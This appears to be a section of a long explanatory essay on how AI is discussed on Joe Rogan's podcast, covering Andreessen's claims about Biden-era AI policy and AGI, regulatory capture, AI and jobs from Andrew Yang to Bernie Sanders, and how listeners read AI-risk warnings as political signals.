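Andreessen and Horowitz announced their endorsement of Trump in July 2024 and gave AI, taxes and cryptocurrency as their three main reasons, according to Fortune (2024). Andreessen's answer to Rogan left out two of these reasons. The two men had already discussed AI with Trump over dinner, and on their podcast they read out his party's promise to repeal Biden's AI order. Andreessen gave at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump political committees, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*.

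The account of what officials said in the meetings comes from Andreessen. TechCrunch reported that the meetings took place in May 2024, and noted that it was unclear whom he had met or how the others would remember the discussions. In January 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he and Horowitz had met senior White House staff together. Horowitz is a second witness, but he has the same financial interests as Andreessen.

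Andreessen's later versions kept the same core and added detail. He told Bari Weiss, the founder of The Free Press, that officials wanted AI to be a business of "two or three big companies working closely with the government", in a passage that MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, reprinted. He also said they had reminded him that the government classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. The United States did make nuclear weapons research secret in 1946. But by 2024, the basic methods of modern AI had been public for years, and researchers all over the world were using them. (Andreessen and his wife were small early investors in The Free Press, as it disclosed.)

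Biden's published policy was much milder. His executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, how they protected its files, and what their safety tests found. That threshold was nearly five times the estimated number of calculations used to train GPT-4, so it exempted almost every start-up. The reports were compulsory, although TechCrunch described the order as a set of voluntary commitments. But developers needed no license, and the order did not limit how many companies could build AI. In July 2024, two months after the meetings, the Commerce Department advised against restricting open-weight models and recommended monitoring them instead. That advice is hard to reconcile with a plan to leave AI to three companies, because it let anyone keep downloading their competitors' models.

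Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, discussed Andreessen's criticism with the journalist Ezra Klein in 2025. In the excerpt from *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, Klein summarized the administration's record as voluntary measures and a request for safety data. Buchanan said that officials should understand what they are doing before they act, and that his team had been building institutions for its successors. These remarks describe a cautious policy but do not directly answer what Andreessen said he heard.

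Sam Altman responded directly, saying he had been in meetings with the administration and other companies and had never heard a plan like that, TechCrunch reported. His denial is some evidence against the claim, although he may not have been in the same meetings, and OpenAI would have been one of the few companies to benefit from such a plan.

Andreessen may have mistaken a forecast for a threat. He told Rogan that start-ups could not succeed and that officials would not permit them to. The first claim could be an ordinary prediction, since the most advanced models cost enormous sums to train, but the second describes a ban. An official could also have described ideas then circulating in Washington, such as Gladstone AI's licensing plan, which the State Department had paid for but not adopted. Andreessen evidently did not treat the field as closed to start-ups, since his own firm kept investing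 and in September 2024 helped fund Safe Superintelligence, an AI start-up about three months old. He probably did hear something that alarmed him, but there is no good evidence that the Biden administration had decided on the plan he described.

The clearest cases of government pressure on AI companies came under Trump. In February 2026, he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, accusing the company of trying to make the Department of War obey its terms of service, according to MRC Free Speech America. The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* reported that the department also labeled the company a supply chain risk. The export controls on Anthropic's models followed in June. In July, Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with the administration before a release but did not explain them, according to *Altman says OpenAI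 made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026). None of this closed the market to start-ups, but Andreessen had endorsed Trump partly to keep the government from controlling AI companies.

### The claim that AGI has arrived

Andreessen returned in episode #2501 on May 19, 2026, and said that AI had passed the AGI threshold about three months earlier. He named GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.3. ForkLog's *Bots Manage Bots* noted that he cited no scientific definition or consensus among researchers. According to TechRadar's *'We crossed that about 3 months ago'* (2026), he called the models "as smart as a person" and said that ChatGPT had passed the Turing test years before.

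In that test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran it in 2025 with five-minute conversations, and judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to play a character. This is impressive, but the test measures how well a machine can pass for a person in a short chat, and a machine that passes could still be unable to do a week's work.

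Whether Andreessen is right about AGI depends heavily on the definition. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed a scale whose lowest level of AGI requires a system to match or slightly exceed an unskilled person across a wide range of mental tasks. It placed the ChatGPT of 2023 at that level. The next level requires a system to match the median skilled adult. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The models Andreessen was talking about easily pass the lowest of these tests, but he offered no evidence that they meet OpenAI's definition.

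*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, compares AI with a well-educated adult on ten mental abilities, each worth 10 percent. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored just under 60 percent overall and zero on storing new long-term memories. The models Andreessen named were newer and better, but the result still shows how a system can beat experts at mathematics and lack the ability to learn a job over several months, which every employee needs.

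METR's figure of 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, published the same month, supports Andreessen better, though most of the tasks behind it involved software. If AGI means doing most intellectual work about as well as a capable human, he was therefore probably premature in May 2026, but not absurdly so. In August, OpenAI's chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, said on a16z's own podcast that society may already have entered an AGI era without fully recognizing it (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam*). His employer also benefits when people believe this.

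The claim fits poorly with Andreessen's 2023 essay, which dismissed the danger partly by treating AI as an ordinary program under human control. By 2026, he was describing software as smart as a person and, according to ForkLog's headline, bots that manage other bots. He could reply that AGI has arrived and nobody has died of it. That would count against anyone who expected disaster once AI reached human level, but Bostrom and Yampolskiy worry mainly about systems far more capable than people.

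### What Altman and Huang concede

Sam Altman admits danger much more readily than Andreessen. Five months before his October 2023 episode, he told a Senate committee that if AI goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong", and proposed an agency to license the most powerful models. He keeps developing AI because he thinks developers can't establish safety in a laboratory and have to learn from public use. Fortune (2023) compared his remarks that October with Andreessen's and found that they were often much the same in substance, though Altman's caused far less outcry. Both men held that safety shouldn't stand in the way of releasing new technology. Learning from public use is risky with a model that can break into computer networks, and by September 2026 Altman was submitting such a model to the government before release. The model, Astra, was OpenAI's first at its "critical" level for cyber capability.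 Altman called the Trump administration's voluntary review of it a "productive process" and said closer work with governments would matter more as AI advances, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most AI developers use, was more reassuring in December 2025. He told Rogan that AI had become perhaps 100 times more capable in two years, and that much of the gain had gone into making models reason in steps, look things up and check their answers, which he counted as progress on safety. He accepted that attackers would also have AI, but expected defenders to keep up by sharing what they learn. He thought change would be gradual enough for people to adapt, and that the United States was in a technology race it must not lose. Huang is right that models make fewer mistakes when they check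 their work, but this doesn't improve their aims, and the same step-by-step reasoning helps them break into other people's networks. A slowdown would also reduce demand for his chips, so he has as large a stake in the answer as anyone who has discussed AI with Rogan.

### When rules protect large companies

Andreessen's best argument against regulation is regulatory capture, which doesn't depend on whether AI is dangerous. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

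The simplest mechanism is a fixed cost. Suppose a license requires lawyers, tests and paperwork that cost every company $10 million a year. A company with $20 billion in sales would spend 0.05 percent of its sales on the license, while one with $20 million would spend half. The large company may dislike the rule and still gain from it, because the rule drives out smaller competitors. Licensing helps established companies further if the government limits the number of licenses, exempts models already on the market, or relies on the largest developers to write the tests.

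There is evidence that this happens. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied how the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, affected Google's app store. They found that about a third of the apps left and the number of new ones fell by half. The law applied to small developers as well as large ones, and many small ones apparently decided that complying was not worth the trouble.

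By contrast, a rule that exempts small companies makes the leading companies pay costs that their smaller rivals do not. SB 1047, the California bill that Musk supported and the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Liability can also favor smaller companies if a developer pays in proportion to the harm it causes.

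Exemptions do not solve every problem for start-ups. A well-funded start-up can cross a limit on computing power before it has any customers. Many start-ups also build on open-weight models from large developers, and a16z argued that SB 1047 would discourage those developers from publishing their models by making them responsible for what others did with the models. This is a real drawback of the bill, but lawmakers could write a rule without that provision.

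The capture argument also implies that large companies will want regulation, and the evidence for that is mixed. Altman's request for licenses in 2023 fits well. But OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, as a16z did, which suggests that they did not expect the bill to protect them from competition. Nvidia lobbied in 2025 against a bill that would have made American chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. In May of that year, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

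When Weiss asked whether large companies wanted rules to hold back smaller ones, Altman said he supported regulating only "new and untested" work at the frontier, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. In July 2026 he backed federal AI legislation and said he was "certainly" in favor of safeguards against cyberattacks, but did not discuss a specific bill, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*. A company can support regulation in general while opposing each bill that would bind it. *The Great A.I. PAC Crackup* (Krietzberg, 2026) described the subtext of Altman's meetings with officials and lawmakers in Washington in early June as persuading them not to stifle OpenAI with regulation.

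Anthropic is a harder case because it has supported rules that apply to itself. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A Semafor reporter who had covered the industry for years judged that Anthropic's leaders were sincere and that the disagreement was philosophical. Dario Amodei, the company's head, called such claims inaccurate and said Anthropic and the administration agreed on key areas of AI policy, according to Newsio's *Anthropic CEO disputes Trump AI czar David Sacks' claims* (2025). He added that SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, exempts smaller companies, and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. Anthropic may still gain from rules it can afford to follow more easily than some rivals can. But the test of capture is how a rule affects competitors,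 and SB 53 is poorly suited to driving out start-ups.

Political money goes to both sides. In August 2025, a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who favor light regulation and a single federal standard in place of state laws. Its model was an earlier cryptocurrency industry committee that had about $85 million to spend in early 2024, according to Puck. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety bill for the largest AI developers. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side.

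Andreessen presents regulation as a fight between start-ups and the large companies that want to shut them out. But a leading investor in start-ups and the president of one of those large companies are both funding Leading the Future to oppose the same rules.

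## Job loss, from Andrew Yang to Mark Zuckerberg

Andreessen also rejects the fear that AI will cause mass unemployment. Rogan has taken that fear seriously since February 12, 2019, when Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur seeking the Democratic nomination for president, spent almost two hours on the show (#1245). Yang worried most about truck drivers. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told Rogan that AI would soon do the work of software engineers, whose jobs had once seemed much safer.

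### Yang's forecast

Yang expected driverless trucks to start taking shifts from people within six to ten years. CDLLife's *Presidential candidate says driverless trucks will cause ‘mass riots’* explained that these trucks don't need the rest breaks that safety rules require for human drivers. In remarks quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation's *‘Mass Riots’*, Yang imagined some of the country's 3.5 million truckers parking across highways and getting "their guns out", and others drinking themselves to death or taking overdoses. He based this on factory workers in Michigan, Ohio and Indiana, where he said suicides had spiked after workers lost their jobs to automation.

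During the campaign he also argued that automation had helped elect Donald Trump. He told WBUR (2019) that Trump's victory was "a giant red flag" and a sign that tens of millions of people were desperate. In a video for Big Think, he said automation had eliminated four million manufacturing jobs in Michigan, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin, Missouri and Iowa. That can't be right, because those six states had only about four million manufacturing jobs in 2000 and well over two million in 2019. Four million is plausible only as a national figure, and competition from Chinese imports caused part of the national loss.

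There is better evidence for the political half of his claim. In *Political Machinery* (2018), Frey, Berger and Chen found that Trump gained more support in places where industry had installed more robots, and they estimated that with fewer robots he would have lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. But fewer than 80,000 votes decided those three states, and with margins that small, many other things could also have changed the result.

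Yang's remedy was a universal basic income, an unconditional payment of $1,000 a month to every adult, which he called the Freedom Dividend. It would have cost roughly $3 trillion a year before savings on other benefits, when total federal revenue was about $3.5 trillion. It would also have replaced less than a quarter of the wages of the median heavy-truck driver, who earned $54,320 in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*.

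### Before and after Rogan

Yang's campaign had less than $39,000 in cash at the end of 2018 and about 8,000 donors before the episode. Within weeks it had more than 47,000 donors, according to The Daily Beast's *How Little Known Andrew Yang May End Up on the 2020 Debate* (2019). By March 12 he had the 65,000 he needed to qualify for the first Democratic debate. He raised $1.7 million in February and March, 95 percent of it after he appeared on the show, according to his campaign's figures in Business Insider India's *Longshot 2020 presidential candidate Andrew Yang is using an online meme army* (2019).

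Other outlets also helped Yang. He wrote on his campaign blog that Time, CBS and Fox had all run stories about him that same week, and he soon appeared on Tucker Carlson's program and the radio show The Breakfast Club. But his campaign manager called the Rogan episode the turning point, and people at a rally in Manhattan often said they had discovered him or become real fans through the show, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Andrew Yang will give you $1,000 a month if he’s elected*. The money and attention brought him few votes. He was at 1 percent in one poll shortly before the episode, and he left the race a year later after winning less than 3 percent in the New Hampshire primary.

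### The drivers seven years later

Driverless trucks arrived roughly when Yang said they would. In May 2025, a little over six years after the interview, the company Aurora began hauling freight in Texas without drivers. By the end of June 2026, its trucks had covered nearly 440,000 driverless miles and were running ten routes across the southern United States, according to *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026). A long-haul trucker drives about 100,000 miles a year, so Aurora's trucks had driven about as far in those 14 months as four or five truckers drive in a year.

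The mass job losses have not happened. Aurora had 25 trucks operating in mid-2026, hoped to have a couple of hundred by the end of the year, and lost $270 million in a single quarter, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). The United States had about 2.2 million heavy-truck drivers in 2024, up from 1.6 million in 2010. Yang's figure of 3.5 million evidently included people who drive lighter vehicles. Government forecasters expect 4 percent more heavy-truck drivers by 2034 and about 238,000 job openings a year, mostly to replace people who leave, according to O*NET OnLine's *Oregon Employment Trends*.

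Those openings matter for Yang's prediction of riots because trucking companies could absorb a small loss of jobs by hiring fewer new drivers, without dismissing anyone. Aurora's manufacturing partner aims to reach production of 1,000 trucks a year. If each truck ran around the clock and did the work of three drivers, a year's production would replace 3,000 people, or a little over 1 percent of the annual openings. Production could grow much faster, though, and Yang's ten years do not end until 2029.

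Yang still campaigns for a basic income, but he now says he should have warned consultants, law graduates and programmers before truckers, according to South Park Commons' *Is AI about to Tear Society Apart?*. Musk's warning to Rogan about desk jobs fits that order, since he expected physical work such as cooking and farming to last much longer.

### Zuckerberg's engineer

Zuckerberg told Rogan that "probably in 2025" Meta and other companies would have an AI that could work as "a sort of mid-level engineer" (Fortune, 2025). He said it would be expensive to run at first and then get cheaper. Eventually, he said, "AI engineers instead of people engineers" would write much of the code in Meta's apps, including the code for its AI (Sportskeeda, 2025).

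It is hard to say whether this prediction came true, because mid-level engineers do more than write code. They also interpret vague requests, choose between designs, notice when a change will break something else, and take responsibility when it does. By the end of 2025, AI agents could write a lot of code, but people still supervised them.

Meta's figures suggest that AI was helping its engineers more than replacing them. In January 2026 its finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that output per engineer had risen 30 percent since the start of 2025, mostly because of AI coding agents. Over the same year, Meta's total workforce grew about 6 percent. The company chose how to measure output and has an interest in telling investors that its spending on AI is paying off.

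Other companies usually report how much of their code AI writes. Google put the share at well over 30 percent in spring 2025, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in autumn that it was about 90 percent for many of his company's teams. These figures don't measure how many programmers AI has replaced. If a programmer spends a third of the week typing code and AI takes over 90 percent of the typing, the programmer saves less than a third of the week and will spend some of that time checking what the AI wrote.

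### When higher output means more jobs

Jensen Huang made a similar distinction on the show in December 2025, between a job's tasks and its purpose, using radiology as his example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon be better at reading scans. AI did spread through radiology, but the number of radiologists grew. Huang said this was because studying scans is a radiologist's task and diagnosing disease is the purpose, so faster scans let hospitals treat more patients. He accepted that people whose whole job is one task are in more danger.

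Whether he is right depends on how much sales grow. Suppose 100 programmers each finish 10 projects a year, or 1,000 in all, and AI doubles each programmer's output to 20. If customers still want 1,000 projects, 50 programmers can finish them and the other 50 lose their jobs. But each project now takes half as much labor, so companies can charge less. If the lower price leads customers to buy 2,000 projects, employment stays at 100. If they buy 3,000, employers need 150 programmers. Jobs increase only if sales grow faster than output per worker.

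Automation can first add jobs and later cut them in the same industry. The economist James Bessen found that during the 19th century, machines took over 98 percent of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth in the United States. Yet the number of weavers rose, because cheap cloth let ordinary people own more than one set of clothes. Once people had enough cloth, further improvements reduced the number of jobs.

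The calculation also assumes that every project still needs a programmer. If AI can do a whole project alone, companies will meet extra demand by buying more computing power instead of hiring. Andreessen's optimism depends heavily on this assumption. The summary of his 2026 conversation with Rogan describes AI as giving one person abilities that used to require a team of experts. That is very good for that person, but the rest of the team will need demand for a lot of new work to stay employed.

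### What has happened to employment

The best-known evidence of harm is a Stanford paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. It used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to follow millions of workers month by month, and ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do. From late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 percent relative to that of people the same age in less exposed ones. Older workers in the exposed occupations did not suffer the same decline. An August 2026 update put the gap for young workers at 19 percent.

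The update's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, and studies of the whole workforce support that conclusion. Economists at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution examined how quickly Americans changed occupations after ChatGPT's release and found no clear disruption by the autumn of 2025. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3 percent of their working time and had almost no effect on pay or hours. Both studies predate the much more capable agents of 2026.

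These findings are compatible with a real problem for young people. Suppose workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs make up 2 percent of the workforce. If their employment falls by 19 percent, total employment falls by less than 0.4 percent, which is easy to miss among ordinary changes in the economy. Employers can also cut junior jobs by not hiring new graduates, without laying anyone off.

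Economists disagree more about whether AI caused the gap. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, which hurt technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic. A change in American tax law that year also made it more expensive to employ software developers. Job postings for programmers began falling before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't explain the start of the decline.

The Stanford economists tried to rule out these causes by comparing more and less exposed workers inside the same company. If high interest rates make a company cut all its hiring, both groups shrink and the gap between them doesn't change. The gap remained, even when they left out technology companies. But the comparison can't rule out that a company short of money may cut junior programmers before junior nurses for reasons unrelated to AI. AI probably accounts for part of the gap, especially since the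 gap grew to 19 percent long after the shocks of 2022.

### Who gets the gains

Bernie Sanders came on the show in June 2025 (#2341) and talked more about who would profit from AI than about whether it would take jobs. He said technology had made workers far more productive over the previous 52 years, while their pay after inflation had stagnated or fallen and wealth had moved to the richest 1 percent. The source is Speak's machine transcript, *#2341*.

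One government series supports him on pay. After inflation, average weekly earnings for workers below management level were slightly lower in 2024 than in 1972. But those workers also worked fewer hours a week on average, and their hourly earnings had risen slightly. Measures that include health insurance and other benefits show a larger increase, though still much smaller than the growth in productivity.

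Sanders wanted workers to get some of the gains as time off, through a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. Rogan called it "not a radical idea at all." A worker who goes from 40 hours to 32 has to produce 25 percent more per hour to match their old output. If AI makes that possible, the worker gets an extra day off, but the employer gets the same output for the same wages. Companies are therefore unlikely to offer this unless a union or a law makes them.

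Rogan then asked what Ford should do if machines could build better cars around the clock and the company no longer needed most of its workers. Sanders said repeatedly that he had no magic answer. He proposed health care that doesn't depend on having a job, so that a laid-off worker with diabetes could still get insulin. He also praised Norway's oil fund, worth $1.7 trillion according to the figure on Rogan's screen.

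That fund is worth about $300,000 for each Norwegian. Norway spends roughly 3 percent of it a year, or $9,000 a person, which is not far from Yang's $12,000 for each adult. An American fund of the same size per person would need about $100 trillion. The Norwegian state owned the oil, whereas private investors own the AI companies, so the American government would have to tax those companies or acquire shares in them. Rogan himself suggested a similar fund, into which companies that replace people with robots would pay part of their extra profit.

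Musk expects AI to create so much wealth that sharing it will be easy. He told Rogan in October 2025 that AI and robots could bring a "universal high income" and make work optional, after a great deal of disruption. But even if factories produce plenty for everyone, someone will still own them, and people without wages will need some claim on the output. Yang responded to Musk's idea on another podcast that a basic income has to come first, according to StationLM's *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis*.

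### Why left and right both listen

People of different politics can accept the claim that AI will take jobs without accepting much else. Most adults have seen a factory or shop close, or know someone who lost a job, and they can check a forecast against their own town within a few years without relying on experts. Human extinction has no precedent, so a listener has to trust experts or follow a long argument about machines that do not exist yet.

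The claim also fits stories that the left and the right already tell. Sanders presents automation as the latest way for owners to take from workers. People on the right can present it as another blow to the towns and families that suffered when factories closed. Carlson said in 2018 that he would stop driverless trucks from taking drivers' jobs. Business Insider India reported that Yang's online supporters included disappointed Trump voters as well as liberals. In November 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make companies report layoffs caused by AI.

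They agree much less about what to do. A basic income would cost trillions, a shorter work week would interfere with employers, and a ban on driverless trucks would protect jobs but give up a technology that may save lives. Reporting layoffs costs little and commits nobody to any of these policies, which is probably why it drew support from both parties.

Rogan doesn't fully agree with either side. He told Sanders that he supports a basic income, and that his family was on welfare and food stamps when he was a child and worked its way out. He also mentioned rioters who had set fire to Waymos, the driverless taxis he sees all over Austin. He disagreed with burning them but called it "directionally correct", saying that automation was the enemy.

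### From lost jobs to lost purpose

Rogan said Yang had persuaded him about basic income years earlier, but he had not expected automation to come so fast. He described a video of a Chinese coal operation where trucks run day and night, park themselves and recharge with almost no people present. He asked what use a shorter work week is if no jobs are left. He worries most that people with a basic income would no longer "have meaning" without their work. His example was a mechanic whom everybody in town recommends. A monthly check could replace the mechanic's wages, but not people's need for him.

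Some evidence for this comes from *Marienthal* (1933), a study by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel of an Austrian village after its textile mill closed and left most families without work. People had far more time to read, yet borrowing from the village library fell by about half, even though the library had stopped charging. But the villagers were also very poor, so the study can't separate the effects of losing purpose from those of losing income.

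A recent American experiment instead gave people money while jobs were still available. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues studied 1,000 people with low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years, the amount Yang had proposed. Sam Altman helped pay for the study. Compared with people who got $50 a month, they worked about 1.3 hours less a week. Most kept working even though they had a little less need to, which suggests that a basic income of this size would not destroy the habit of work, but the study does not show how people would live if nobody wanted to hire them.

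When Rogan shifts the subject from income to meaning, he also changes what a listener might ask of politicians. Congress can tax a company or shorten the working week, but it can't make a mechanic feel needed. When Sanders discussed a future in which machines did much of the work, Rogan called it "inevitable", and if it is, only the question of meaning is left. Employment figures do not yet support that assumption, and the decisions Sanders wanted to talk about, such as who owns the machines and who gets the free time, would affect how many people ever face Rogan's question.

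Sanders tried to answer it anyway, saying that people live for work, love and knowledge. Rogan thought people could find other interests. He said he would probably play pool eight hours a day if he never worked again, though he has long been rich enough to do that and still records several episodes a week.

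## How claims about AI risk come to be read as political signals

Listeners can check a forecast about truck drivers for themselves, but few can judge the computer science behind Roman Yampolskiy's claim that nobody can control superintelligence. Instead, they consider who is making the claim, who gains if people believe it, and which political side usually makes it.

These are reasonable questions. A patient who can't read a scan has good reason to trust a radiologist over a man selling a cure. When Rogan told Yampolskiy that people with AI companies always gave him the cheerful answer, he was asking who gains. But two listeners can answer these questions differently, so the same warning may persuade only one of them.

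### How suspicion cancels a warning

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI will escape human control, and then hears a guest warn that it will. The value of the warning depends on how much more likely the guest would be to give it if it were true than if it were false. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio, and it changes the listener's odds as follows:

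odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

A 20 percent chance that a warning is true is the same as odds of 1 to 4. If a guest would give the warning whether or not it is true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The warning is more informative when it comes from an executive whose company would lose business if people believed it. If he would give it 30 percent of the time when it is true and 5 percent of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 6, so the odds become 6 to 4, a 60 percent chance.

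Now the listener hears that the executive wants a licensing law that would shut out his competitors. If the listener decides that the executive would have given the warning whether or not it was true, the ratio returns to 1 and the belief to 20 percent. Even partial suspicion causes most of this drop. The last row of the table assumes that the executive is equally likely to be honest or a schemer who gives the warning 90 percent of the time, whether or not it is true.

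| What the listener thinks of the speaker | Chance of a warning if it is true | Chance of a warning if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would warn in any case | 90% | 90% | 1 | 20% |
| Speaks against his interest | 30% | 5% | 6 | 60% |
| May be honest or scheming | 60% | 47.5% | About 1.3 | 24% |

A listener who discovers a motive should go back to 20 percent, but no lower. A person with a motive to say something may still be right, so becoming *less* worried because an untrustworthy person gave the warning is usually a mistake. Repetition can also mislead, and guests on the show often cite the same few company heads. A second executive with the same ratio who reached his view independently would raise the belief from 60 to 90 percent, but one who merely repeated the first would not change it.

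Sam Altman's warnings fit two rows of the table. When he says that AI could go badly wrong, one listener believes him because a businessman would hardly alarm his own customers without a reason. Another suspects self-interest because he asked Congress to require licenses that OpenAI could easily afford. Yampolskiy runs no AI company, but a skeptic can say that he has built his career on the claim that AI can't be controlled and would repeat it whether or not it was true.

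*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) measured a similar effect with a chatbot as the speaker. Some participants read short messages implying that ChatGPT was biased against their party. ChatGPT then corrected their mistaken beliefs 28 percent less than those of people who had read a neutral message, even though the researchers had told it to stay truthful. The loss is much smaller than in the invented example, perhaps because the example contains only a warning, while a conversation, like a three-hour interview, contains arguments that people can weigh for themselves.

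### Zaller and Kahan on political cues

*The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), by the political scientist John Zaller, is an influential account of how people use information about which side an argument comes from. Zaller argued that politicians, journalists, experts and other elites supply most of the arguments in public debate. People who follow politics closely hear more of these arguments. They reject the ones that conflict with their values only if they notice the conflict, which they often do because they know who is behind the argument. When polled, they answer from whatever considerations come to mind.

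Zaller's account predicts that when elites agree, the most attentive people are the most likely to agree with them. But when elites split by party or ideology, attentive people split too, while inattentive people change less because they miss the cues. He found this pattern in opinion on the Vietnam War. Attentive liberals supported the war early on and turned against it after liberal leaders did. Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, note that elites can influence opinion especially easily on international issues because these are remote from most voters' everyday concerns. The same should apply to superintelligence, which nobody has encountered.

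One objection to Zaller is that politicians also follow voters, so agreement between a leader and his supporters doesn't show who persuaded whom. Another is that many experiments on cues give people little to judge by except a party label. In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), John Bullock gave participants both the parties' positions and a detailed description of a policy. The description generally affected their views at least as much as the parties' positions did.

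Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, thinks people have a stronger reason to follow their side. A person who is wrong about climate change does almost no harm to the climate, but one who disagrees with all his friends about it may lose them. Kahan argues that people therefore judge evidence in ways that protect their standing in their group, which he calls identity-protective cognition. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), he and his colleagues showed about 1,100 Americans a table of results that was easy to misread. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers usually read it correctly. When the same figures were about gun control and crime, they did much better if the correct answer suited their politics, which suggests that they used their skill to defend their side.

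That finding has not held up well. Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021 and found that people favored answers that suited their politics, but found no good evidence that numerical skill made this worse, as Kahan had described. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised a deeper objection in 2020. Someone with years of reasons for thinking that gun control works will sensibly double-check a table that shows the opposite, even if he has no wish to protect an identity. Researchers who see only his answer can't tell whether it reflects his identity or his earlier reasons.

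*What governs attitudes towards AI* surveyed 3,524 American adults and found that individualism and egalitarianism, values Kahan uses to describe cultural groups, were important influences on their attitudes to AI. But an egalitarian may fear AI only because it could make a few people very rich, whereas Kahan's mechanism also requires that an opinion about AI already mark a person as belonging to one side. Better information about AI should help listeners if Zaller is right that they are taking a shortcut, but if Kahan is right, some will use it to defend what their group believes.

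### Four political readings of the warnings

The show has aired at least four political interpretations of AI danger, and the same proposal can fit more than one.

Calls for caution about AI can sound like calls for censorship. The fight over COVID-19 advice prepared listeners to hear them that way, and Musk's stories about "woke" AI extended the association to chatbots. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that Republican leaders had already framed social media moderation as biased and a threat to free speech. Treating caution as censorship benefits Republicans and companies that want fewer rules. It also confuses safeguards against dangerous uses with limits on offensive speech, though a company can stop its model from helping to make a biological weapon and still let it tell offensive jokes.

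Andreessen argued that caution about AI protects large firms. This argument invites the suspicion in the worked example because it suggests that anyone who warns about AI has a hidden motive. On the right, it favors investors who oppose licensing. A left-wing listener can share the suspicion of big companies but conclude that the government should break them up.

When the Harris brothers talked about Chinese spies, they made AI danger a matter of national defense. This framing favors politicians who are hawkish on China and appeals more to Republicans. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a poll in which six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently on AI regulation, while six in ten Democrats wanted it to coordinate with other countries. The national defense framing can support tighter security, but opponents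 of regulation can also use it to make caution look disloyal. In a May 2026 article, the writer Robert Wright accused the pro-AI lobby of doing this by smearing Bernie Sanders and the researchers Max Tegmark and David Krueger as stooges of China.

Sanders and Yang presented AI as something a rich technology elite is doing to ordinary people. This framing helps populists in both parties, but in 2026 it was probably more useful to Democrats because Trump had allied himself with the AI companies. In September, he and leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord under which the companies would police themselves (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers*, 2026).

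### What supporters of each party think

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but by June 2025 the two parties were about equally concerned. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that the share of Democrats who felt more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in June 2025. Among Republicans, the share fell from 59 percent in 2023 to 50 percent. Among all adults, it was 52 percent in June 2026, almost unchanged from a year earlier, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

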